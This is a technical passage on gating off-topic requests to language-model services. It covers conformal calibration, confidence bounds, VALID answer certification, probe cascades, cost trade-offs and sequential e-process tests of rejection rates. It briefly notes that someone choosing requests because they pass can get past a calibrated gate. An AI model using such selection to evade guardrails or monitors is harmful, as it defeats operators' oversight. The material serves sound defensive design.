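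Detection can be impossible to learn even when in-scope and out-of-scope requests don't overlap. Fang and colleagues proved this in a second impossibility result, which applies when the available rules have limited complexity but can accept infinitely many different inputs. For fully connected neural networks, detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Requests of limited length are finite in number, but there are far too many for this to help.

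They also found a more useful condition for cases where valid traffic follows one of a finite number of distributions. Detection is then learnable exactly when a single rule comes close to the lowest achievable false-rejection and false-acceptance rates for every out-of-scope source that might appear. This would hold if one boundary separated card questions from everything else customers might send. The bank can't determine from in-scope examples whether such a boundary exists.

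Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, made the task easier by removing the limit on complexity and letting the required number of examples vary with the traffic. The absence of overlap was still not enough, but either of two further assumptions was:

- **A minimum distance.** Every out-of-scope input lies more than a known distance from every possible in-scope input. The method can then accept anything within that distance of an in-scope example and reject the rest. It never accepts an out-of-scope input, and its false rejections become rarer as the examples fill the in-scope region.
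- **Smoothness.** The two kinds of traffic don't overlap, and the probability density of at least one of them changes gradually, at no more than a known rate.

If the in-scope region also has a known maximum width, some fixed number of examples is always enough, but that number can be impractically large. Hidden states in Llama 2 7B have 4,096 dimensions, and covering a ball in that space with balls of half its radius takes at least 2^4096 of them. Real requests probably occupy a much smaller part of the space, but the operator can't use the theorem to check this or to find the minimum distance.

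The theory loosely fits SCOPE's results, since gates did well on very different text and badly on neighbouring banking questions. But it doesn't give an operator the false-acceptance rate for a particular gate.

### Good ranking with no rejections

AUROC doesn't give that rate either. On P2, with newsgroup posts in scope and sentence pairs out of scope, Li and colleagues calibrated four scores to a 5% target, with these average results over five seeds:

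| Score | AUROC | Out-of-scope requests rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.75 | 40% |
| Mahalanobis | 0.84 | 0% |
| PCA | 0.81 | 0% |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.80 | 0% |

Mahalanobis distance can have the highest AUROC and still catch no out-of-scope requests. AUROC compares out-of-scope requests with all in-scope requests, while the gate's threshold depends only on the highest-scoring 5% or so of in-scope requests.

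Suppose that 84 of 100 in-scope requests score below every out-of-scope request, and the other 16 score above all of them. The AUROC is then 0.84. A threshold that rejects the top 5% of in-scope requests lies among those 16 scores, above every out-of-scope score, so the gate rejects no out-of-scope requests. The same can happen at a 5% target with an AUROC as high as 0.95.

Something like this probably happened in P2. Newsgroup posts vary a lot, and some contain long quotations or computer code, which may put them further from the in-scope average than a tidy pair of English sentences. Li and colleagues don't report the score distributions, so this is a guess.

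The linear probe's 40% is unreliable because its standard deviation across seeds was 26 percentage points. Mahalanobis distance caught more out-of-scope requests on P4 than on P2 despite a lower AUROC.

The same problem is common in image recognition. Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak (2024) point out in *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* that thresholds set to accept 95% of familiar images can let through 60% to 96% of unfamiliar ones on a standard benchmark.

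### A limit for one named source

An operator can measure false acceptance for any source it can sample, such as programming exercises from a chatbot's logs. If the frozen gate accepts 30 of 500 exercises that were not used to design it, the measured rate is 6%, but the true rate for this source could be higher.

The Clopper–Pearson upper limit accounts for this uncertainty. At 95% confidence, it is the acceptance rate at which the probability of 30 or fewer acceptances would be 5%. For k acceptances among n independent requests, the limit is the 95th percentile of a Beta(k + 1, n − k) distribution. With 30 acceptances among 500 requests, the distribution is Beta(31, 470) and the limit is 8.05%. The operator can therefore say with 95% confidence that the gate rejects at least 91.9% of requests from this source.

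With 6 acceptances out of 100, the measured rate would also be 6%, but the limit would be 11.5%. With 300 out of 5,000, the limit would be 6.6%. Very small samples can't support a useful limit. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* notes that 25 examples can't certify an error rate below 10%, even if they contain no errors. The limit would be 11.3%, and getting it below 10% takes 29 examples without an error.

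The calculation needs only accept-or-reject decisions, so it also works for a language model prompted to judge requests. Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, used it to choose prompts for detecting attacks. Their simpler method generates several candidate prompts, discards those whose upper limit on missed attacks is too high, and keeps the one that accepts the largest number of harmless requests. The chosen prompts met the target for missed attacks on separate test data from four datasets.

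Because this method tests several candidate gates on the same sample, Jawad and colleagues apply a Bonferroni correction. An operator comparing five gates at 95% overall confidence would calculate each gate's limit at 99% confidence. If a gate accepts 30 of 500 out-of-scope requests, the correction raises its limit from 8.05% to about 8.9%.

The limit applies only to the source sampled. A gate might accept 6% of programming exercises and 60% of mortgage questions, so its overall false-acceptance rate would depend on how many of each arrive. Reporting the sources separately is better because a change in the mix would make a combined figure out of date even if the rate for each source stayed the same.

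To estimate the rate at which out-of-scope requests get through on live traffic, the operator also has to check accepted requests. Vishwakarma and colleagues have people label every rejected input and a random share of the accepted ones, and the later system *ASAT* (2025) does the same. Each out-of-scope input in the accepted sample then represents others that nobody checked.

Suppose a service receives 10,000 requests and rejects 800, of which reviewers find 400 to be out of scope. They also check 5% of the 9,200 accepted requests, or 460, and find 5 out of scope. Each of these 5 represents 20 accepted requests, so about 100 out-of-scope requests got through. The estimated false-acceptance rate is 100/(400 + 100), or 20%. This estimate is rough because it depends on only five requests, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 8% to 37%. Checking more accepted requests would narrow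 the interval.

### Calibrating on out-of-scope requests

The operator can also apply conformal calibration to out-of-scope requests from a named source, to bound how often the gate falsely accepts them. With 500 held-back requests and a 5% target, the gate accepts a new request only if its score is below the 25th lowest of the 500 scores. By the rank argument, a new request from the same source gets through with probability at most 25/501, or 4.99%.

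This does not bound the false rejection rate, so the operator has to measure it on valid requests. In Li and colleagues' comparison on CLINC150 banking, a threshold that caught 95% of out-of-scope requests rejected none of the valid ones with the linear probe, 58% with the directional probe and 96% with Mahalanobis distance.

Calibrating in this direction makes sense when a false acceptance is much more harmful than a false rejection. Vishwakarma and colleagues give the example of a system that reads brain scans and refers unfamiliar ones to a doctor. Their method starts by referring every scan, then relaxes the threshold as the doctors' labels accumulate, keeping an upper limit on the false acceptance rate below the target. The limit holds at all times with high probability, provided the traffic doesn't change. The system can't accept anything until it has enough labelled unfamiliar cases,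 and the number needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the target. A 2.5% target therefore needs about four times as many as a 5% target.

For most chatbots, ordinary calibration is the better default, because turning away customers usually costs more than answering an occasional off-topic question.

### Two thresholds

A single threshold can meet both targets only if the in-scope and out-of-scope scores are far enough apart. Otherwise the operator can use two thresholds and send the requests between them to a further check, such as a language model that reads the written scope:

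1. Set the lower threshold at the 25th lowest score among 500 out-of-scope requests. Accept anything below it.
2. Set the upper threshold at the 25th highest score among 500 in-scope requests. Reject anything above it.
3. Send the rest to the further check.

Before that check, the gate wrongly accepts at most 5% of requests from the out-of-scope source and wrongly rejects at most 5% of valid requests. The check's errors add to both rates. If the lower threshold is at or above the upper one, the scores are separated well enough that any single threshold between those two meets both targets.

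Kalan, Deng and Hamidi study a more general version in *Classification with Abstention Under Class-Conditional Error Constraints* (2026), and trace it to work by Lei in 2014. They learn one region that contains nearly all of the first class and another that contains nearly all of the second, and make the overlap, where the classifier abstains, as small as possible. In the worst case, the unnecessary part of the overlap shrinks only with the square root of the number of labelled examples, so halving it takes about four times as many.

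The news classifier that Vangala and Vangala studied follows a similar rule, but its labels are topics instead of "in scope" and "out of scope".

A score that fails with one threshold can still be useful with two. In the earlier example, 84% of in-scope requests scored below every out-of-scope request and 16% scored above them all. Suppose 1,000 requests arrive and 100 are out of scope. The gate immediately accepts 756 in-scope requests and about 5 out-of-scope ones. It sends 99 in-scope and 95 out-of-scope requests to the further check, so this more demanding check handles only about a fifth of the traffic.

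The gate also rejects 45 requests outright, and all of them are valid. A sample of out-of-scope requests would reveal this, because none would score above the upper threshold. The operator should then remove that threshold and send those 45 to the check as well.

### Errors among the flagged requests

In that example, the false-rejection rate is exactly its 5% target, but every outright rejection is a mistake. The false discovery rate measures this problem. Bates and colleagues define it for outlier detection as the expected share of normal cases among those flagged. For a gate, it is the expected share of valid requests among those rejected.

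The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate over a batch of m requests. The operator sorts the requests' conformal p-values, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most k/m times the target rate, and flags the k requests with the smallest p-values.

With 500 calibration requests, no p-value can be below 1/501. In a batch of 1,000 with a 10% target, the procedure therefore flags either no requests or at least 20. It suits an overnight review of suspicious traffic better than deciding on each request as it arrives.

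Conformal selection extends the idea to choosing cases with a desired property, such as promising drug candidates. *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values* (2022) introduced the method, which computes a p-value for the hypothesis that a case lacks the property, then applies Benjamini–Hochberg. *Selection from Hierarchical Data with Conformal e-values* (2025) explains that the method controls the false discovery rate as long as the labelled examples and the new cases are exchangeable.

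An operator could use this method to select requests to answer. The false discovery rate would then be the expected share of out-of-scope requests among those accepted. This can be very different from the false-acceptance rate, which is the share of out-of-scope requests that are accepted. For example, if a gate accepts 855 of 900 valid requests and 50 of 100 out-of-scope ones, the false-acceptance rate is 50%, but only 5.5% of the accepted requests are out of scope.

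The false discovery rate is also an average over many possible datasets, so the share of mistakes in one batch can be well above it. In *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference*, Song, Jin and Candès (2026) give upper limits on the share of mistakes in the batch being tested. They simulate how the p-values of normal cases vary together and use this to construct a limit that holds at every threshold at once with, say, 90% confidence, so the operator can look at the results before choosing a threshold.

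### Bounding the answer instead of the request

All these rates are averages over some source of requests. In *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) instead give a guarantee that holds for every possible input. Their method, VALID, limits the probability that the system will produce any particular off-topic answer.

VALID uses a second language model, the guide, which its developers train only on text from the permitted subject. The guide is usually small and never reads the user's request. For each request x, the system does the following:

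1. The main model writes an answer y.
2. The system calculates the probability that the main model would write y in response to x, and the probability that the guide would write y without any request.
3. It divides the first probability by the second. If the result is at most 2^(kN), where N is the number of tokens in y and k is a setting, it returns the answer.
4. Otherwise it tries again, up to T times in total, and then declines to answer.

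If M(y | x) is the probability that the complete system answers x with y, and G(y) is the guide's probability for y, the theorem is:

M(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) · T · G(y), for every x

In any one attempt, the system can return y only if the main model's probability of writing it was at most 2^(kN) · G(y). With up to T attempts, the probability that the system returns y is therefore at most T · 2^(kN) · G(y). This bound doesn't depend on the request x, so rewording the request can't raise it.

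For example, with a 50-token answer, k = 3 and one attempt, the limit is (8/100)^50, or about 10^−55, if the guide gives each token a probability of 1/100. If the guide gives each token a probability of 1/5, the limit is above 1, so it doesn't restrict the answer. The guide therefore needs to give off-topic text a much lower probability than on-topic text, but it doesn't need to generate good text.

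Emde and colleagues tested VALID on Shakespeare, computer science news and medical questions. With k set so that the system rejected 10% of on-topic texts, the limit was below 10^−10 for 95% of off-topic texts in all three tests.

The medical test used Llama 3 8B with a guide of 184 million parameters, about a fortieth of its size. Keeping the limit at or below 10^−5 for every answer in an off-topic test set required rejecting 15% of valid answers. The table shows the effect on PubMedQA, a medical benchmark, when a correct answer counts only if VALID would let it through.

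| Limit for each off-topic answer | PubMedQA score |
|---|---|
| None | 73.4% |
| 10^−5 | 66.7% |
| 10^−10 | 47.7% |

Each limit applies to a single answer, but an off-topic question usually has a huge number of possible answers. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that adding up the limits for all of them is impractical. They suggest that a service with 10 requests per second could aim for a limit of about 10^−9 if it can tolerate one forbidden answer a year. That limit is low enough for one particular answer, which would appear at most 0.3 times a year on average, but a thousand forbidden answers at the limit could together appear about 300 times a year.

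The guide doesn't see the request, which also has a drawback. "Once a year" is a sensible answer to a question about tax returns, so VALID might also allow it as an answer to how often someone should shower.

VALID uses more compute than a gate because the main model has to write a full answer before the check, and may have to do so several times. The operator must also train the guide and run it on every answer. VALID also needs the main model's token probabilities, which some providers don't supply. Jawad and colleagues note that the interface for Anthropic's Claude models doesn't provide them.

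A conformal gate can't provide the same guarantee, even if the operator calibrates it on out-of-scope requests. Its limit on false acceptance applies only if new requests resemble random draws from the source of the calibration requests. A measured false-acceptance rate of 6% means that some out-of-scope requests pass the gate. Someone who chooses requests because they pass isn't drawing at random, and the gate may accept everything this person sends.

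A company worried about deliberate misuse could run both, using the gate to turn away most off-topic requests with little compute and VALID to check the answers to the rest. But a gate that rejects 5% of valid requests, followed by VALID at the setting that rejected 15% of valid answers, could together turn away up to a fifth of legitimate requests.

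## Counting the cost of rejection

Whether a gate is worth running depends on how often it makes each kind of mistake and how much harm each kind does. Calibration fixes one of these error rates at ε, a value the operator has to choose.

### A cost formula

Let π be the out-of-scope share of traffic and D the share of out-of-scope requests that the gate rejects. Let C_R be the cost of turning away a valid user, C_A the cost of answering an out-of-scope request, and C_G the cost of running the gate on one request. The average cost per request is then

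(1 − π) · ε · C_R + π · (1 − D) · C_A + C_G

Without a gate, the service answers everything and the average cost is π · C_A. The gate therefore saves

π · D · C_A − (1 − π) · ε · C_R − C_G

per request, and it loses money if this is negative. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives an objective of the same form for monitors of AI agents: the benefit of true alarms minus the cost of false ones and of the monitor.

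C_A should include only the costs that a rejection avoids. It should exclude the cost of reading the request, because the model has to read a request before the gate can reject it. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (Franc, Prusa and Paplham, 2023) handles this by giving correct rejections a separate cost and subtracting it.

They also derive the best possible rule for someone who knows exactly how both kinds of traffic are distributed. Leaving aside the quality of answers to valid requests, the rule rejects a request when it is more than (1 − π)/π · C_R/C_A times as likely to occur in out-of-scope traffic as in valid traffic. With equal costs, this factor is 9 when 10% of traffic is out of scope and 99 when 1% is, so rejecting a request as a rare kind of misuse requires much stronger evidence.

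Franc and colleagues concede that the costs are hard to set because they often come in different units, such as lost customers and seconds of computing time. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) avoids this problem by capping the false-rejection rate and minimising false acceptances under that cap. *SCOD* (2024) combines a minimum acceptance rate for valid inputs with a relative cost for each out-of-scope input accepted. A conformal gate uses ε as its cap, but the operator still needs a reason for choosing 5% over 1%. A rough ratio of C_R to C_A is enough to make that choice, because C_G is usually tiny.

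### Choosing ε

Suppose 10% of traffic is out of scope, and the operator has measured D at several values of ε on development data. The table gives the saving per 1,000 requests, ignoring C_G, in units of the cost of answering one out-of-scope request. The 94% detection rate is the linear probe's result on P3, where travel requests were in scope and banking requests were not. The other detection rates are made up for illustration.

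| ε | Out-of-scope rejected | Saving if C_R = 0.2 | Saving if C_R = 1 | Saving if C_R = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 70% | 69 | 66 | 48 |
| 1% | 80% | 78 | 71 | 35 |
| 2% | 88% | 84 | 70 | −2 |
| 5% | 94% | 85 | 49 | −131 |
| 10% | 97% | 79 | 7 | −353 |

The best of these targets is 5% if a false rejection is a minor annoyance, 1% if false rejections and false acceptances are equally harmful, and 0.5% if a false rejection is five times as harmful. Moving from 2% to 5% catches 6 more out-of-scope requests per 1,000 but turns away 27 more valid users, so it is worthwhile only if the harm of a false rejection (C_R) is less than about 0.22 times the harm of a false acceptance (C_A).

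If only 1% of traffic is out of scope and false rejections and false acceptances cost the same, the gate with the 0.5% target still saves about 2 units per 1,000 requests, but all the gates with higher targets make a loss. If a false rejection instead costs five times as much as a false acceptance, every gate makes a loss.

Rejection is harder to justify for a company that only wants to save computing time. If losing a valid user costs 100 times as much as answering a programming question, and 10% of traffic is out of scope, even a gate that catches every out-of-scope request saves money only if ε is below about 0.11%. Setting ε that low takes at least 899 calibration requests. Li and colleagues describe their 5% setting as balanced, but they don't assign a cost to either kind of error.

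Because D differs between out-of-scope sources, it is sensible to repeat the calculation with the lowest rate measured on any source that matters.

### Who gets rejected

Suppose a gate with ε = 5% and a detection rate of 94% receives 10,000 requests. If 10% of the requests are out of scope, the gate rejects 450 valid requests and 940 out-of-scope ones, so about 32% of the rejected requests are valid. If 1% are out of scope, it rejects 495 valid requests and 94 out-of-scope ones, so about 84% of the rejected requests are valid.

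A better probe would hardly change the second figure. Even with perfect detection, 83% of the rejected requests would still be valid, because so few requests are out of scope. A smaller ε helps much more. At ε = 0.5%, the figure would fall to 41% even if the gate caught only 70% of out-of-scope requests.

These calculations are per message, but a customer judges the whole conversation. Gao calculates that if each message has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 22.6% over five messages and 40.1% over ten. Errors in a real conversation are probably not independent, in which case the figure for ten messages could be anywhere from 5% to 50%.

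An operator who wants at most 5% of valid conversations to contain a false rejection can calibrate on whole conversations. Each calibration conversation gets the score of its highest-scoring message, and the usual procedure then sets the threshold from these scores. This raises the threshold for rejecting any single message, so the gate will catch fewer out-of-scope requests. Calibration also requires complete conversations that no gate has interrupted.

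When most rejected users are valid customers, the rejection message should be written for them. A bank's assistant should say that it may have misunderstood, name a few things it can do, and invite the customer to rephrase. It shouldn't tell someone who has just asked about her card that it only answers banking questions. The bank also shouldn't suspend accounts because of a few rejections.

Rephrasing a wrongly rejected request won't always work, because the same probe scores the new wording and may reject it again. The rejection message therefore needs to offer a route that doesn't depend on the probe, such as a menu of common tasks or a link to a member of staff. A menu that opens the lost-card form helps a bank customer without helping someone who wants free Python code, whereas an "answer anyway" button would help both.

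### What the gate costs and what it saves

In Li and colleagues' timing test, the linear gate added 1.5%, or about 0.14 milliseconds, to the forward pass. The reported times, which are rounded, rose from 9.6 to 9.8 milliseconds. Mahalanobis distance was slower, at 10.0 milliseconds. Li and colleagues ran their experiments on a single A100 graphics processor but don't give the batch size or input length for this test. The figures exclude the layer search, which the operator has to run before deployment and again if the model changes.

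Spanioli and David (2026) confirm in *GateWatch* that probes can slow a real serving system very little. They ran 1,000 small probes at once inside vLLM, a program for serving language models, and kept 97% to 98% of its normal throughput. Each probe checks whether a few selected features are present in the hidden states and combines the results with simple logic. A probe uses nearly four features on average, each with a weight vector as long as the hidden state, whereas SCOPE's linear probe needs only one such vector. The best ordinary activation probe was more accurate than theirs.

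Rejecting a request saves the time the model would have spent writing an answer. If each later pass also took 9.6 milliseconds, a 300-token answer would take about 2.9 seconds. On that assumption, the gate recovers its running time if it stops one such answer in every 20,000 requests. Servers that handle many requests together spend less time on each token, but C_G would still be very small compared with the other costs.

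Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, measured how much skipping generation can save in a related setting. They trained probes on the prompt's hidden states to predict the answer a model would reach after writing out its reasoning. When a probe was confident, the system returned the probe's prediction and skipped the reasoning. On 27 text-classification datasets, this cut the number of passes by 65% on average and reduced accuracy by at most 1.4 points. The saving on individual datasets was as low as 4.7%, because the probes weren't always confident enough for the system to use their predictions.

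The model must process the prompt before a request can be rejected. This is little of the total work for a short question with a long answer, but most of it when a customer pastes in a 20,000-token contract and asks for a 50-token summary. Rejecting that request after the first pass avoids only 50 of the 20,050 tokens the model would have processed.

A gate at an early layer could save more in such cases, since rejecting the contract at layer 8 of 32 would avoid about three quarters of the total work. But early layers may separate the requests poorly. Ashok and May found that probes at early layers predicted the model's behaviour badly, and that whether middle or late layers worked better depended on the dataset. They weren't testing whether probes could detect out-of-scope requests, so an operator with many long documents should measure D at a few early layers before ruling them out.

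### Asking instead of refusing

A clarification question can make a mistaken rejection much less costly. den Hengst, Altmeyer and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Intent Classification and Clarification for Fast and Accurate Intent Recognition*, designed a system that decides when to ask one. It starts with an ordinary classifier that gives each possible intent a probability:

1. Conformal calibration on labelled requests sets a minimum probability for an intent to count as plausible. The list of plausible intents then contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 97%.
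2. If the list has one intent, the service handles it as usual.
3. If it has several, up to a limit of seven in most of the tests, a language model turns them into a question such as whether the customer wants to report a lost card or order a new one.
4. If the list is longer than that, the service asks the customer to rephrase or hands the conversation to a person.

The table gives results for three datasets, including private data in Dutch from the banking industry.

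| Dataset | Target | True intent on the list | Single intent | Average options in a question | Too ambiguous to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150, in-scope requests only | 99% | 99% | 97% | 2.7 | 0% |
| Banking77 | 97% | 98% | 73% | 2.8 | 4% |
| Dutch banking data | 90% | 91% | 25% | 3.5 | 11% |

The questions were short, but on the Dutch data most customers would have had to answer one before getting help, even with a less demanding target. The method would probably be less convenient in practice than it looks on the public datasets. den Hengst and colleagues didn't measure how customers reacted or thoroughly check the wording of the questions.

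The method is a poor substitute for a filter that rejects out-of-scope requests. Den Hengst and colleagues tried flagging requests with too many plausible intents as out of scope. They measured the result with the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged requests that are out of scope with the share of out-of-scope requests caught. With the standard settings, the method scored 0.07 out of a possible 1 on CLINC150. An out-of-scope request can still resemble one known intent closely enough to produce a short list of plausible intents, so the method misses it.

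Tuning the settings on out-of-scope examples raised the score to 0.91, but den Hengst and colleagues warn that these settings would produce many more questions, with more options in each. On Banking77, where the out-of-scope requests were about air travel, tuning raised the score from 0.76 to 0.90.

Combining the two methods makes more sense. The gate flags requests that look out of scope, and the service answers them with a short list of likely intents instead of a refusal. The list is useless to someone looking for free code. If this reduces C_R from 5 to 0.2 in the earlier example, the best target rises from 0.5% to 5%, and the gate catches 94% of out-of-scope requests instead of 70%.

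### Passing doubtful requests to a larger model

In a cascade, a probe that needs little compute classifies the clear cases, and a model that needs more compute classifies the rest. The best figures on compute come from detectors for misuse and for high-stakes conversations, so they may not apply to detecting out-of-scope requests.

Kramár and colleagues needed two thresholds for a cascade that uses a probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect cyberattack requests. Their method for choosing them starts by sending every prompt to Flash. It then reassigns prompts to the probe from the two ends of the score range, beginning with those that add the least error for each call to Flash avoided. Reassigning prompts sometimes reduces the error, because the probe is right about some prompts that Flash gets wrong.

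A cascade reportedly made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The setting with the fewest errors sent about 8% of prompts to Flash according to the main text, but about 3% according to an appendix. If the forwarded prompts are of typical length, forwarding 8% would cost about a twelfth as much as forwarding all of them, so the one-fiftieth figure probably describes a setting that forwards fewer.

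The paper also shows how cost weights affect a detector's behaviour. Kramár and colleagues weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic at 50, missed attacks at 5, and false alarms on harmless cybersecurity questions at 2. The 50 partly reflects how rare attacks are, so these weights combine costs with base rates, as the terms of the cost formula do. In an earlier version, which weighted missed attacks at 1, their chosen type of probe flagged 0.2% of ordinary short prompts and missed 17% of short attacks. With a weight of 5, it flagged 0.7% and missed 9%.

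McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, looked for conversations in which a bad answer could do serious harm. Their probe used hidden states that Llama-3.3-70B had already computed, so it needed about a millionth of the compute of comparable language-model classifiers. They ranked the conversations by probe score, sent those closest to the median to a larger classifier, and averaged the two scores. This typically matched the larger classifier's performance with a third to a half of the compute. For example, a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B did as well when run on only the 40% of conversations closest to the median as when run on all of them.

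Sending requests with scores near the median to the larger model suited the test data, half of which were high-stakes. In a service where only 1% of requests are out of scope, requests near the median are clearly valid, so using the larger model on them would be wasteful. Fixed thresholds like those in the Gemini cascade are better for a live gate.

McKenzie and colleagues also found that their best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations at a 1% false-alarm rate, while the best language-model classifier caught 55%. They conclude that neither the probes nor most language-model classifiers should be used alone where false alarms directly affect users.

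In the simplest cascade for a scope gate, the larger model reviews only the requests that the probe rejects. The larger model can only reverse rejections, so the bound on false rejections still holds without recalibration. Cascades that also review accepted requests, or that average two scores, need to be calibrated as a whole.

Suppose the gate receives 1,000 requests, 100 of them out of scope, and rejects 45 valid and 94 out-of-scope ones. The larger model reviews these 139. If it clears 36 of the valid requests and 5 of the out-of-scope ones, the service rejects 9 valid requests instead of 45, and the valid share of rejected requests falls from 32% to 9%. The review is worthwhile if the benefit of accepting 36 more valid requests outweighs the burden of 139 calls to the larger model and 5 more off-topic answers.

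## Testing a stream of requests

If a gate calibrated to reject 5% of in-scope requests rejects 139 of 1,000, something has probably changed. SCOPE's second stage tests whether a stream of requests draws more rejections than in-scope traffic should. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that the right kind of question for deployed models generally is whether the system's behaviour has changed, instead of whether one answer is good.

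An ordinary significance test is enough if the operator runs it once, after a number of requests fixed in advance. But most operators want to test continually, and each test is another chance of a false alarm. *Who Drifted* (2026) measured this effect on streams of scores from automated evaluations of language models. A standard test at the 5% level, repeated after every observation, raised a false alarm on 75% of unchanged streams from one dataset and 67% from another.

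### A bet against the baseline

An e-process allows continual looks. Imagine a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and bets on each of the gate's decisions before seeing it. The odds are fair if the gate rejects at a baseline rate b. Li and colleagues set b to their bound on false rejections, ε + 1/(M + 1), or 5.2% with 500 calibration requests. The gambler suspects that the true rate is higher, at some value p₁ chosen before the stream begins. Each decision then multiplies the money by a factor:

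- p₁ / b after a rejection
- (1 − p₁) / (1 − b) after an acceptance

The evidence, E_t, is the money after t requests. It equals the probability of the observed decisions if the rejection rate is p₁, divided by their probability if the rate is b.

With the default p₁ = 0.30, a rejection multiplies the evidence by 5.77 and an acceptance multiplies it by 0.738. Three rejections in a row bring the evidence to 192, and three among the first five requests bring it to 105.

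The null hypothesis is that the gate rejects each request with probability at most b, whatever happened before. If that probability is q, the expected factor is

q · p₁/b + (1 − q) · (1 − p₁)/(1 − b)

At q = b, this is p₁ + (1 − p₁) = 1. At a lower q, it is less than 1 because the larger factor comes up less often. So under the null, the expected evidence after the next request is never more than the current evidence, which makes the evidence a supermartingale.

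Ville's inequality turns the property into a limit on false alarms:

P(E_t ≥ 1/α for some t) ≤ α

If the null is true, the chance that the evidence ever reaches 1/α is at most α. To see why, suppose the gambler stops on reaching 100. The gambler's expected money is still at most 1, but it would be more than 1 if the chance of reaching 100 were above 1%.

Li and colleagues use α = 0.01, so the threshold is 100, and they call crossing it a certificate. The operator can check after every request without weakening the limit. A certificate remains valid even if the evidence later collapses, because the inequality applies to the highest value the evidence ever reaches.

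The threshold is slightly stricter than it has to be, because the evidence usually jumps past it rather than landing exactly on it. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows that for a related test at α = 0.05, a threshold of 18.7 would be enough instead of 20, or 11.2 if the operator commits to stopping after 200 observations.

### Choosing the assumed rate

The evidence grows on average only if rejections are frequent enough to offset the acceptances. With the default settings, the rejection rate must exceed 14.8%.

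Even a modest amount of off-topic traffic can cause this problem. Suppose 10% of requests are out of scope, and the gate rejects 94% of those and 5% of the valid ones. The total rejection rate is 13.9%, nearly three times what it should be, yet the evidence shrinks on average. The service may still get a certificate, because a cluster of rejections can push the evidence above 100 before it declines. If the decisions are independent, about 30% of streams never get a certificate, however long they run.

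A smaller p₁ fixes this but makes the test more sensitive to baseline errors. The last column of the table gives the limit on false certificates if the gate's true false-rejection rate is 7% instead of 5%, which can happen with an unlucky calibration set.

| p₁ | Factor per rejection | Factor per acceptance | Break-even rate | Average wait for a certificate at 13.9% | Limit on false certificates at a true rate of 7% |
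|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.92 | 0.949 | 7.4% | About 100 requests | 50% |
| 0.15 | 2.88 | 0.897 | 9.3% | About 90 requests | 9% |
| 0.20 | 3.85 | 0.844 | 11.2% | About 120 requests | 5% |
| 0.30 | 5.77 | 0.738 | 14.8% | Some streams never get one | 3% |

Evidence grows fastest when p₁ equals the stream's actual rejection rate, so 0.15 is close to ideal for this service. Li and colleagues tried several values and chose 0.30 to balance sensitivity with safety on valid traffic. That value suits their test streams, most of which contained only out-of-scope requests.

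An operator who doesn't know what rejection rate to expect can run two e-processes and average them. The average is also an e-process, so Ville's inequality still applies. Kuang and Xia (2026) combine different kinds of bet this way in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*. With p₁ set to 0.15 and 0.30, three rejections in a row bring the average to 108, which is still enough for a certificate. The service with a 13.9% rejection rate would need somewhat more than 100 requests on average to get a certificate.

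### Certificates in the SCOPE experiments

Li and colleagues ran the test on all six conditions with the default settings. The table gives the share of requests each calibrated gate rejected and the share of streams that got a certificate.

| Condition | Linear probe: rejected | Linear probe: certified | Mahalanobis: rejected | Mahalanobis: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1, different task | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
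| P2, new kind of text | 40% | 85% | 0% | 0% |
| P3, neighbouring subject | 94% | 100% | 92% | 100% |
| P4, fine boundary | 4% | 1% | 18% | 76% |
| P5, paraphrases | 13% | 40% | 100% | 100% |
| P6, unchanged traffic | 6% | 2% | 5% | 1% |

The test depends on the gate rejecting out-of-scope requests more often than valid ones. On P1 and P3, the linear probe rejects nearly every request, so a certificate usually takes three or four requests. On P4, the probe rejects requests no more often than it would in valid traffic, so the test has no excess of rejections to detect, even though every request in the stream is out of scope.

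The linear probe's P6 result is two certificates in 100 streams, which is above the 1% limit but could easily be chance.

For each of five random seeds, Li and colleagues shuffled one fixed set of decisions into 20 different orders to make the 100 streams. The certificate rate therefore measures how much the result depends on the order of arrival, and is little guide to how much it would vary with new requests. Shuffling also breaks up any bursts or trends, which real traffic is likely to have.

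The evidence is a product, so it ends at the same value in all 20 shuffles, and only its peak differs. The final value alone would be misleading, as P5 shows. There, the linear probe rejects 65 of the 500 paraphrases, and the evidence ends near 10⁻⁸ in every order. Yet 40% of the streams got a certificate, because enough of the rejections happened to come early.

Another result is hard to explain. On P3, a nearest-neighbour score rejected 67% of requests, but only 85% of its streams got a certificate. At that rejection rate, a certificate should take about five requests on average, and nearly every stream should get one. Li and colleagues mention an evaluation budget but don't say how many requests it allows.

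None of the streams mixed valid and out-of-scope requests. The 100% on P3 comes from a stream of only banking questions sent to a travel assistant. If such questions were a tenth of the traffic, the same gate would reject 13.9% of requests, as in the earlier example, and its certificates would be much less reliable.

### The gap in the guarantee

Ville's inequality limits false certificates to 1% only if the null hypothesis holds for valid traffic, which requires the gate's actual rate of rejecting valid requests to be no higher than the 5.2% baseline. Conformal calibration doesn't ensure this, because its guarantee is marginal and holds only on average over calibration sets. With 500 calibration requests, the actual rate follows a Beta distribution and exceeds 5.2% for about 39% of calibration sets.

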